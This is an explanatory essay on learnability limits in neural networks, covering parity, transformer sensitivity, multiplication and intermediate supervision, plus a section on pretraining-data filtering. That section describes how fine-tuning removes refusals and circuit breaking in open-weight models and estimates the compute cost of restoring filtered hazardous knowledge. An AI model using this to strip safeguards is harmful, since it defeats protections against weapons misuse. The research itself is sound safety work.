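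The parities of any two different sets of bits are uncorrelated across all strings. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of a set is the product of its bits. Multiplying the parities of two different sets cancels the bits they share, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The product of the remaining bits is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. If we search for a target parity by measuring how well other parities correlate with it, every candidate therefore scores 0 until one has exactly the right set of bits, which scores 1.

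Each labelled string gives one equation, modulo 2, about which bits count, so a little over 30 random strings are usually enough to identify a hidden parity in 30-bit strings by Gaussian elimination. The difficulty is for learners that rely on averages over many examples, as gradient-based training does.

### The gradient for 30 hidden bits

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits in a string. For strings of length d, each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to compute any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, it was still at chance after a reasonable training time.

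Their explanation starts from the gradient itself. Let p be the network's output on a string, h the correct answer (+1 or −1), and g the list of slopes of p in every parameter. With the squared loss ½(p − h)², the gradient averaged over all strings is

∇L = E[p g] − E[h g]

Only the second term depends on the target. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared lengths of E[h g], summed over all 2^d parities, total at most G², where G² is the average squared length of g. The average over the parities is therefore at most G²/2^d. The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers the squared loss and a family of classification losses, and it holds for any architecture and any fixed setting of the parameters.

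There are about 1.07 billion parities on 30 bits, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target (the signal) typically has length at most G/32,768. Training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of roughly G/√B. A batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings, to reduce the error to the size of the signal. At 60 bits, the signal is about G divided by a billion, which is below the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

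The length of E[h g] also measures how much the outputs of nearby models vary in their correlation with the parity h. Among slightly noisy copies of the network, the variance of this correlation is, to a first approximation, proportional to the squared length of E[h g]. For a typical hidden parity, nearby models therefore hardly vary in the direction of the target. The argument from missing variation depends on this condition, which has been proved in this case.

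The proof shows that the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is the target, but not that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes this objection and points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of individual random strings. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) expresses the belief that gradient descent could learn a random parity efficiently from a carefully constructed starting network, even if its designer did not know the target. If this is right, gradient descent fails to learn hidden parities efficiently only when it starts from the usual kinds of network.

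### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of evolution that can test whether a better supply of variants would solve the problem. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes an organism in this model as a function that outputs +1 or −1, and mutation as a randomised procedure that turns one function into another. Fitness is the correlation between an organism's outputs and the ideal ones, and selection compares fitness on a limited sample of situations. A class of targets is evolvable if some mutation procedure gets close to any target in the class using a number of generations and a population size that grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

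The mutation procedure can be any efficient algorithm, so it can do much more than add random noise. In 2008 Feldman proved that this form of evolution can reach exactly the targets that a learner can find with correlational queries. In a correlational query about a target f, the learner chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x)f(x) to within some tolerance. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the equivalence, and *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends it to targets that change over time.

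Such queries are nearly useless for parity because the squares of φ's correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation with φ that differs detectably from zero, so an answer of "zero" rules out at most those 10,000. Eliminating all the wrong parities may take about 107,000 queries for 30 bits and about 10²⁶ for 100 bits. So parities are not evolvable in Valiant's sense. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) reaches the same conclusion from the fact that parities are not learnable from statistical queries.

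In the crossvein experiment, a larger population might eventually have contained a useful mutation, which selection could then have spread. But selection can't favour a useful partial step towards a long parity, because that step has the same fitness as a useless one.

### Why sensitive transformers are brittle

These results depend on the target being hidden, whereas the parity of all n bits is a single known function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn it. Such a network reads the bits one at a time, so it can keep a running parity. Transformers have much more trouble with the same function, so the explanation has to involve their architecture.

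Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty with parity to attention, which combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages over the whole string. In a string of n bits, flipping one bit typically shifts such an average by about 1/n. Because flipping any bit reverses the parity, the network must magnify this small shift enough to change its answer.

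Large weights can do some of the magnifying. The rest has to come from layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, this step makes every difference a thousand times larger. Hahn and Rofin define a quantity called blowup, roughly the product over all layers of the largest such factor, and prove that

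C · E[Blowup²] ≥ as_n / √(n log n) − H/n

Here as_n is the average sensitivity over all strings of length n, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and C is a constant that grows with the size of the weights. For parity, as_n = n, so the main term on the right-hand side is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits. As strings get longer, the weights or the blowup must grow. The right-hand side stays bounded for the first-bit function and for majority (whether more than half the bits are ones).

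A large blowup requires some list of activations to have almost no spread, which happens only if the parameters cancel almost exactly. A small random change to the parameters upsets the cancellation. The spread then increases, the blowup collapses and the network loses its sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem measures this by the average squared change in the output when every parameter moves a little in a random direction, with a total distance of ρ:

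limit of the change, for long strings and then small ρ ≥ limit of as_n/(2n) − L·exp(−Ω(d))

L is the number of layers and d is the width. The last term shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the outputs are exactly +1 or −1, the factor 2 disappears, so for parity the bound is close to 1 in a wide network. The change would be as large if the altered network answered 0, halfway between odd and even, on every string.

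The theorem assumes that d is more than 12 times L, which is true of typical transformers. It also assumes an encoder, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other, with a single output between −1 and 1. The perturbation does not change the positional encodings (the numbers that tell the network where each bit stands). Most importantly, for any given size of perturbation, the theorem holds only for sufficiently long strings, and it does not specify how long.

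Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits fit this account. Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, then added small random noise to the weights. For parity, the damage grew steadily with string length. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew.

However, brittleness describes a solution's surroundings, and gradients can still lead training to a brittle solution. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theory describes the loss landscape and leaves open what training does on it. Their own training runs sometimes found parity. On strings of 25 bits, 39 runs converged, with a sudden drop in loss as brittleness suddenly rose. They discarded the runs that did not converge, so the success rate is unknown, but the result shows that training can reach parity on short strings. The theorem better explains why such a solution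 tends to fail on longer strings, since the slightest deviation from the exact setting ruins the answer once the string is long enough.

### What random initialisation misses

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the parameter space a function occupies. Where Hahn and Rofin use the average sensitivity, they count the strings with sensitivity zero, on which no single-bit change affects the answer. Parity has none of these. They prove that, with probability 1, a randomly initialised transformer of width D with L layers has at least

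N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. A function with fewer occupies a region of zero volume, which random initialisation almost surely misses.

The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Flipping one bit changes the final activations by at most a constant times 1/N, times the blowup on the original string and the blowup on the altered one.
2. A blowup is large only if some list of activations has almost no spread. In a space of D − 1 dimensions, a random shift lands that close to zero spread only very rarely.
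3. On any given long string, the product of the two blowups therefore almost always grows more slowly than N, so the effect of a flip shrinks towards zero.
4. The network must give its answers with a fixed minimum confidence, and a tiny change cannot carry the output from a confident yes to a confident no. The string therefore has sensitivity zero.
5. The probabilities of exceptions, added up over all lengths, have a finite sum, so almost every network has exceptions at only finitely many lengths.

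The theorem assumes that the embeddings and positional encodings are fixed and that the other parameters are drawn uniformly from a bounded region or from certain narrow bell curves. It also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation, whereas real software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that addition, the same researchers show that a transformer with bounded weights eventually fails on every non-constant function, including majority.

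The low sensitivity is more typical of random transformers than of random functions. A random transformer has a 100% chance of having at least one string of sensitivity zero, compared with about 63% for a function on long strings whose answers are each chosen by a coin toss.

For a transformer with D = 512 and L = 6, the exponent is about 37.6, and N^37.6 exceeds 2^N, the total number of strings, until N passes about 310. N must therefore exceed about 310 to be "sufficiently large", so the bound cannot hold at length 100, which Kövér and colleagues used for most of their training experiments. The results of those experiments appear below, with sensitivities calculated for 100 bits.

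| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | none | not learned |
| Majority | about 8 | about 84% | learned perfectly |
| First bit | 1 | none | learned perfectly |

The first-bit function is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Like parity, it has no strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem puts it in a region of zero volume, yet every trained model learned it. Kövér and colleagues reply that their result concerns very long strings, and that failures must appear eventually. This is a fair reply, but a model that misses a function at initialisation may still be able to learn it. For example, if a model has one parameter θ and the loss (θ − 3)², a random starting value equals 3 with probability zero, yet gradient descent converges to 3 every time. To connect initialisation to training, Kövér and colleagues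 use theoretical work that links the volume a function occupies to how well trained networks generalise, though they grant that training is not exactly the random sampling this work describes.

The model may also have failed on parity at 100 bits because training stopped too early. Training ended after 10 passes through the data without improvement, which is fewer than 800 steps with 10,000 training strings and batches of at least 128. Training on parity can show no progress for much longer than that before it suddenly succeeds.

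### Sparse parities and hidden progress

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, documented this pattern for sparse parities, in which only k of the n bits affect the answer. They trained 15 configurations of small networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with k = 2, 3 or 4. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every setting reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly.

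Such a network makes progress during the plateau, rather than wandering at random until it finds the answer. A random search would succeed early in some runs, but Barak and colleagues found no early successes in a million runs. Also, when they repeated a run from the same starting weights with different training examples, it took about the same time.

They explain it with a single neuron that adds up its inputs, all with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs are strings of five bits, written as +1 and −1, and the hidden target is the parity of bits 1 and 2, which is their product. Suppose training rewards the product of the neuron's output and the target. The slope of the average reward with respect to the weight of bit i is then the average of the target times bit i over all strings, with strings whose sum is negative counted as zero. If bit i is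 relevant, it cancels out of the target and leaves the other relevant bit, which is strongly correlated with the sum being positive, so the slope is 3/16. If bit i is irrelevant, the product contains three different bits, and the slope is −1/16.

One step of training therefore raises the weights of the two relevant bits and lowers the other three. This neuron can't compute parity by itself, so its accuracy would barely reflect the change, but a larger network can build on it. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two slopes a Fourier gap. They prove that for this kind of neuron the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2) when k is even, so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. In their experiments, the number of training steps also grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k, although the growth got steeper on larger problems.

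This agrees with the result on hidden parities. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, so the available variation is spread over far fewer targets, and the same theorem allows a target-dependent signal of about G/64, compared with G/32,768 for a fully hidden parity. Networks at ordinary initialisations also happen to give small sets of bits more than an equal share of this variation.

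During the plateau, the weights were already moving in the right direction, but tests of these networks and their neighbours would have shown no sign of the behaviour. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that a target is unreachable, unless we also have an estimate of how long the plateau should last. For a parity of 5 bits out of 100, there are 75 million possible sets of bits, so a plateau of a few hundred steps would be very weak evidence of failure.

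### Four digits times four digits

Multiplication is a less artificial example. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of both a network that failed to learn it and one that succeeded. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 examples to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the eight digits of the product, starting with the units. The networks had 2 layers with 4 attention heads each.

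A model trained in the standard way, on only the factors and the product, got the whole answer right about 1% of the time and about 81% of the individual digits right. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not change this, and neither did using a network with 12 layers. However, Bai and colleagues mention another group's model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, so size may matter more than their own comparison suggests.

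The researchers compared this with implicit chain-of-thought training. A chain of thought is a written series of intermediate steps, in this case the partial products and their running totals. The training examples at first included all the steps, and after each pass through the data the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the chain. By the end, the network had to write the product directly from the factors, as in standard training. The architecture was also the same. The network got 100% of the test problems right, and its training took only 13 passes.

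To see what the network has to compute, number the digits of the factors from the units upwards, a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. Digit k of the product comes from

ĉ_k = (sum of all a_i b_j with i + j = k) + (carry from digit k − 1)

The digit is the remainder when ĉ_k is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole number of tens. For 12 × 34, the values of ĉ are 8, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. In a four-digit multiplication, the units digit depends on one product of digits, but digit 3 (the thousands digit) depends on ten, directly or through the carries. The task resembles parity because parity is a sum modulo 2, each digit here is a sum modulo 10, and leaving out one term usually makes the answer wrong.

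Bai and colleagues found a two-stage arrangement in the successful network. Each first-layer attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. Second-layer heads then retrieve the products they need from those earlier positions. For example, digit 2 of the answer depends on a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, among other products. One first-layer head collects the first pair at the position of b₂ and another collects the second pair there, so a second-layer head can retrieve both at once.

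Two further tests support this account. The first replaced one digit of a factor at random and measured how much the network's output for each digit of the product changed. In the successful network, the middle digits of the product responded to the factor digits they should depend on, while in the failed network some of these dependencies were missing. The second test used a linear formula to estimate the running sum ĉ_k from each network's internal activations. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

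The failed network learned digits 0, 1 and 7 almost immediately and digit 2 later, but it never learned digits 3 to 6. Once the easy digits were right, all the remaining gradient came from the middle ones, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, a setting from which no small step lowers the loss. Their evidence is a flat loss curve, but a very long plateau would look the same, and the sparse-parity runs also had flat curves before they succeeded. The experiment does show that standard training doesn't reach multiplication within 60 passes and that the other procedure reaches it within 13.

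They then repaired the failure without any chain of thought. They attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer, and added a term to the loss that penalised errors in predicting ĉ_k:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (prediction − ĉ_k)²

With this extra term, the two-layer network got 99% of the problems right. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, finishing with digit 5. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the network trained with a shrinking chain of thought, except that one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

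### Supervising the steps in between

The same remedy works for parity. A transformer can write down the running parity after each bit, so for 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends on two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 at any string length. Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this for any process with a fixed number of states, and their brittleness theorem then no longer applies. When they trained a transformer to write these running parities, small changes to its weights did little damage even at lengths of about 300.

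A network that writes its steps also gets extra computation when someone uses it, so this comparison changes the task as well as the training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They gave a network k small pictures, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. One part of the network scored each picture, and another combined the scores. Trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the loss also included the correct slope of each picture, the same architecture reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every k they tested.

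In both this experiment and the multiplication study, the finished network does the whole task in one pass, so the architecture can express the behaviour and ordinary gradient descent can reach it. The extra supervision changed the gradient that training follows. With it, a network that computes one intermediate value correctly, such as a running sum, gets a lower loss. Without it, the network gained almost nothing until the other parts were also in place. Palmer's theory that one-sided animals evolve more easily by way of antisymmetry is similar, because there too an intermediate stage gives selection something to act on.

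Training a model on intermediate steps requires somebody to know what those steps are. Bai and colleagues could supply the running sums because they already knew how to multiply, and they concede that their extra loss is specific to that task. Partial credit in reinforcement learning has the same requirement.

Showing a network the intermediate steps can even make learning harder, if the network can then predict each step without doing the computation that the final answer requires. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies a task where this happens. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre outwards. The only hard part is choosing the first node after the centre, which requires tracing the arm back from its end.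 In standard training, the network predicts each node given all the correct earlier ones, so it can find every later node by looking up a single connection. It learns this shortcut and chooses the first node no better than chance. When Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier nodes during training, the network had to trace longer stretches of the arm. It then learned to solve the task on small graphs, but the method worked less well as the graphs grew.

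## Models whose pretraining left knowledge out

A company that publishes a model's parameters may want some kinds of further training to fail, because anyone can download such an open-weight model and keep training it. If the company has taught the model to refuse questions about biological weapons, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can usually undo the refusals, because the parameters still contain the knowledge needed to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out of the parameters by filtering the pretraining data.

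### Filtering out a subject

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. Their filter first flagged documents that contained several terms from a list of technical vocabulary. A classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then discarded the flagged documents it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

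To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the researchers saw no loss from filtering. The unfiltered model got only a little over 50% on the full biology test, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with expert knowledge.

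They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. It did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subject, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

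The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract, because they had still learned to read scientific English. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

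### A matter of price

A filtered model has the same architecture as an unfiltered one, so some setting of its parameters contains the missing knowledge. Training by reward could reinforce the facts only after the model happened to produce them, but in supervised training each sentence of the missing text produces a large gradient however low its starting probability, as in the one-logit model. Similarly, a breeder whose flock has no variation in a trait can bring in animals from another flock.

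To restore knowledge that a filter removed, someone has to obtain text containing it and train the model on that text. The training takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps, or about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining, is "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps can run many more. They have more hope that the cost of the text will be an obstacle. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

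Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, if the text were already available. They treat the 300 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe them as an amount that the models withstood. If the models did withstand that amount, full recovery would take more training, but even ten times as much would cost under $1,000 in computing.

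Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. This effect grew as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the missing families restored nearly all the lost performance, for under $80 even in the largest model. Most such sequences are public, so the cost of obtaining data offers very little protection here. The cost of computing rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

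### How much text it takes to catch up

Rathi and Radford (2026) studied the same question in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole medical documents from the training data with removing only the medical tokens. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the fraction was one seven-thousandth.

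Fine-tuning quickly makes up a 7,000-fold handicap. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model must be fine-tuned on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives their results in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
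|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model had seen about 20 billion tokens in pretraining, so 0.10 million fine-tuning tokens is one for every 200,000 it had already seen. This differs so much from the 7,000-fold figure probably because a filtered model already has English grammar, general science and much of biology in its parameters, while an unfiltered model stopped at a seven-thousandth of its training has hardly any of that. Fine-tuning only has to add the missing knowledge, and every token it uses is on the subject.

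The figures in the table are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on medical articles, which can fall as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues used questions about particular facts. The two measures can give different results. The models in the table's last column still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, well after their loss on articles had caught up with the unfiltered model's.

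The last column comes from a method that Glarou and Jaggi call suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the medical documents they had filtered out. This pushed the model away from the missing knowledge, and at the largest model size it multiplied the training needed to catch up by 20. The loss on other text changed little, but the model became somewhat worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, mixing false documents about the hazardous subject into the last phase of pretraining, and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents even tended to raise the models' scores, perhaps because it made them better at spotting plausible answers.

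It is less clear how the amount of fine-tuning needed changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pretraining tokens, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. The results differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, whereas the medical experiments gave larger models more. In the table, the fine-tuning needed after document filtering hardly changes while the amount of pretraining text grows ninefold, so the ratio falls. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger protein models also needed more fine-tuning in absolute terms.

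Filtering training data removes only the knowledge that a model can't learn from the remaining text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a small model that had never seen children's stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as a model trained on all the stories did after 65% of its training. Roland and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid training a separate model for every combination of permitted subjects. They added small modules to the network and sent most of what it learned about each sensitive subject into that subject's module, which a developer can later delete. After deletion, the remaining network resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model, but the test used only about 0.5 million tokens, and they expect that fine-tuning on more would partially recover the deleted knowledge.

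Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that other groups trained on data without toxic text, and these models were not reliably harder to turn toxic. The researchers suspect the difference arises because a technical fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, whereas rudeness requires no particular knowledge. This fits the argument from missing variation, because a model trained on polite text still has everything it needs to compose an insult, so nearby models probably vary in how rude they are. They are much less likely to vary in how close they come to stating a laboratory result that was missing from the training data.

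### Memorised but not extractable

A model's training data, and even its parameters, can also contain knowledge that later training can't bring out. The standard demonstration is a set of experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with their birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained a small language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"). They then asked it the same questions about the other half.

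With one biography per person, the pretrained model reproduced the text almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. But after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Larger models and over a thousand passes through the biographies did not help. When each person instead had five biographies that gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

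| Biographies per person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in shuffled order | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the network's activations at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the employer classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The network had in effect stored "the person with this birth date, birthplace, university and subject works at Meta" instead of "Anya works at Meta". A question that gives only the name leaves out the other details needed to reach the answer. The birth date was the one partial exception. It always came straight after the name, and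 the model got it right 33% of the time. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact from the name alone.

From both starting points, the model learned to answer questions about the people covered by fine-tuning almost perfectly. The starting points differed in how much this carried over to everyone else, which corresponds to heritability in the comparison with breeding. If the network has stored facts under people's names, fine-tuning on questions about half of the people can teach it to look up facts about the others. If it hasn't, it has no facts about the others to look up, and the fine-tuning examples don't contain them either.

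Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model which has memorised text word by word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". This is true of the fine-tuning they tried, in which the model had to answer immediately. A model that recited the biography before answering could presumably find the employer in its own text, and fine-tuning on reworded biographies of the other half should teach it those facts directly. The result also depends on the rest of the training data. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with only one biography per person. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved the answers about the others.

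Allen-Zhu and Li report that another group confirmed the main result in the pretrained Llama-7B, and that their own follow-up got similar results with data on 20 million people and a model of 1 billion parameters. Large commercial models do answer such questions after fine-tuning, probably because the web describes well-known people many times in different words. If a fact appears in only one document, or always in the same wording, a model is more likely to memorise it without being able to use it to answer questions, even after fine-tuning.

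### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In the biography experiments, more varied data produced the better starting point. More training on ordinary web text nearly always improves the base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can make the fine-tuned model worse.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They started from published copies saved at many points during pretraining and chose the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the copy from 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it did about as well as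 the copy from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no gain after fine-tuning.

The saved copies all came from a single run in which the learning rate was changing, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights, much as Hahn and Rofin did with transformers that had learned parity. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy copies also improved. Beyond a certain point, more pretraining made the noisy copies worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and with large learning rates the models also got worse at the new task.

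Longer pretraining can therefore improve a model while making the models near it worse, and fine-tuning has to move the model to one of those. Smaller fine-tuning steps do less damage but also limit how much the model can learn.

The effect has appeared only in some conditions. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to handle images, versions with more pretraining did better on images and worse only on some of the model's old abilities. Much of the effect is therefore forgetting. The lower score for following instructions is better evidence that extra pretraining can also make a new behaviour harder to reach.

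A recent theory shows how two models can be equally good after pretraining and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed very simple two-layer networks in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning examples, and training picks the one with the lowest total cost. If the output weights restart at zero, the cost of using a feature depends on

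s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²))

and a larger s makes the feature cheaper. Here β is the weight that pretraining gave the feature, c is the overall scale of the network's initial weights, and λ, between −1 and 1, says how much larger the first layer's initial weights were than the second's.

Suppose λ = 0 and fine-tuning needs to give a feature a weight of 1. If the network started with small weights (c = 0.01), the formula gives a penalty of 1.81 for a feature that pretraining never used and 0.23 for one that already has a weight of 1, so fine-tuning strongly favours features learned in pretraining. If the network started with large weights (c = 1), the penalties are 0.12 and 0.10, and pretraining hardly matters. The ratio λ changes s without changing the solution that pretraining finds, so testing the pretrained model's outputs could not reveal the difference in s.

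This does not explain the OLMo result, because Anguita and colleagues assume that pretraining runs until the model fits its data exactly, and they do not vary how long pretraining lasts. Springer and colleagues separately analyse a linear model, in which sensitivity grows because the network learns its features one after another.

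## Rare actions in a puzzle game: counting successes before training

The filtering experiments changed the knowledge a base model contained. Reinforcement learning also depends on how often the base model takes the right action, and nobody can set that frequency in an ordinary pretrained model. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled it by writing the entire pretraining corpus themselves.

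The corpus consists of short text puzzles. In each puzzle, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. For a locked chest, these might be a key, which is the default tool, and a hammer. In the normal version of the game, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the changed version, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key has just failed can't tell whether they were unlucky or are playing the changed version.

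Suppose 5% of chests are changed. After k failures with the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this chest is a changed one:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With only one try left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.44. An ideal player therefore uses the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

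Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small transformers, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million of these games. The games came from a scripted "Bayesian player" that always began with the default tool and, after k failures, switched with probability π(k). The trained models copied this player closely, giving the hammer 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two.

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limit of four to seven moves. The hammer's share fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures, when the key no longer is. The rise occurred even though the key worked in most of the rewarded games, which might be expected to strengthen the habit of using it.

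### Making the right switch rare

The hammer was a common choice in those games. To make it rare, the researchers mixed in games by a second scripted player, which kept using the default tool until the tool had failed four times, too late to win within the move limit. By adjusting the mixture, they varied how often the corpus showed a switch after two failures, from 1 decision in 23 down to 1 in 23,000. The second player behaved the same way with all the other obstacles, so the general habit of switching early became as rare as the particular switch from key to hammer.

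They tried seven levels of rarity. At each level they trained ten base models with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, which made 210 runs of 102,400 attempts each. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the corpus, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it made up 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer hardly ever did.

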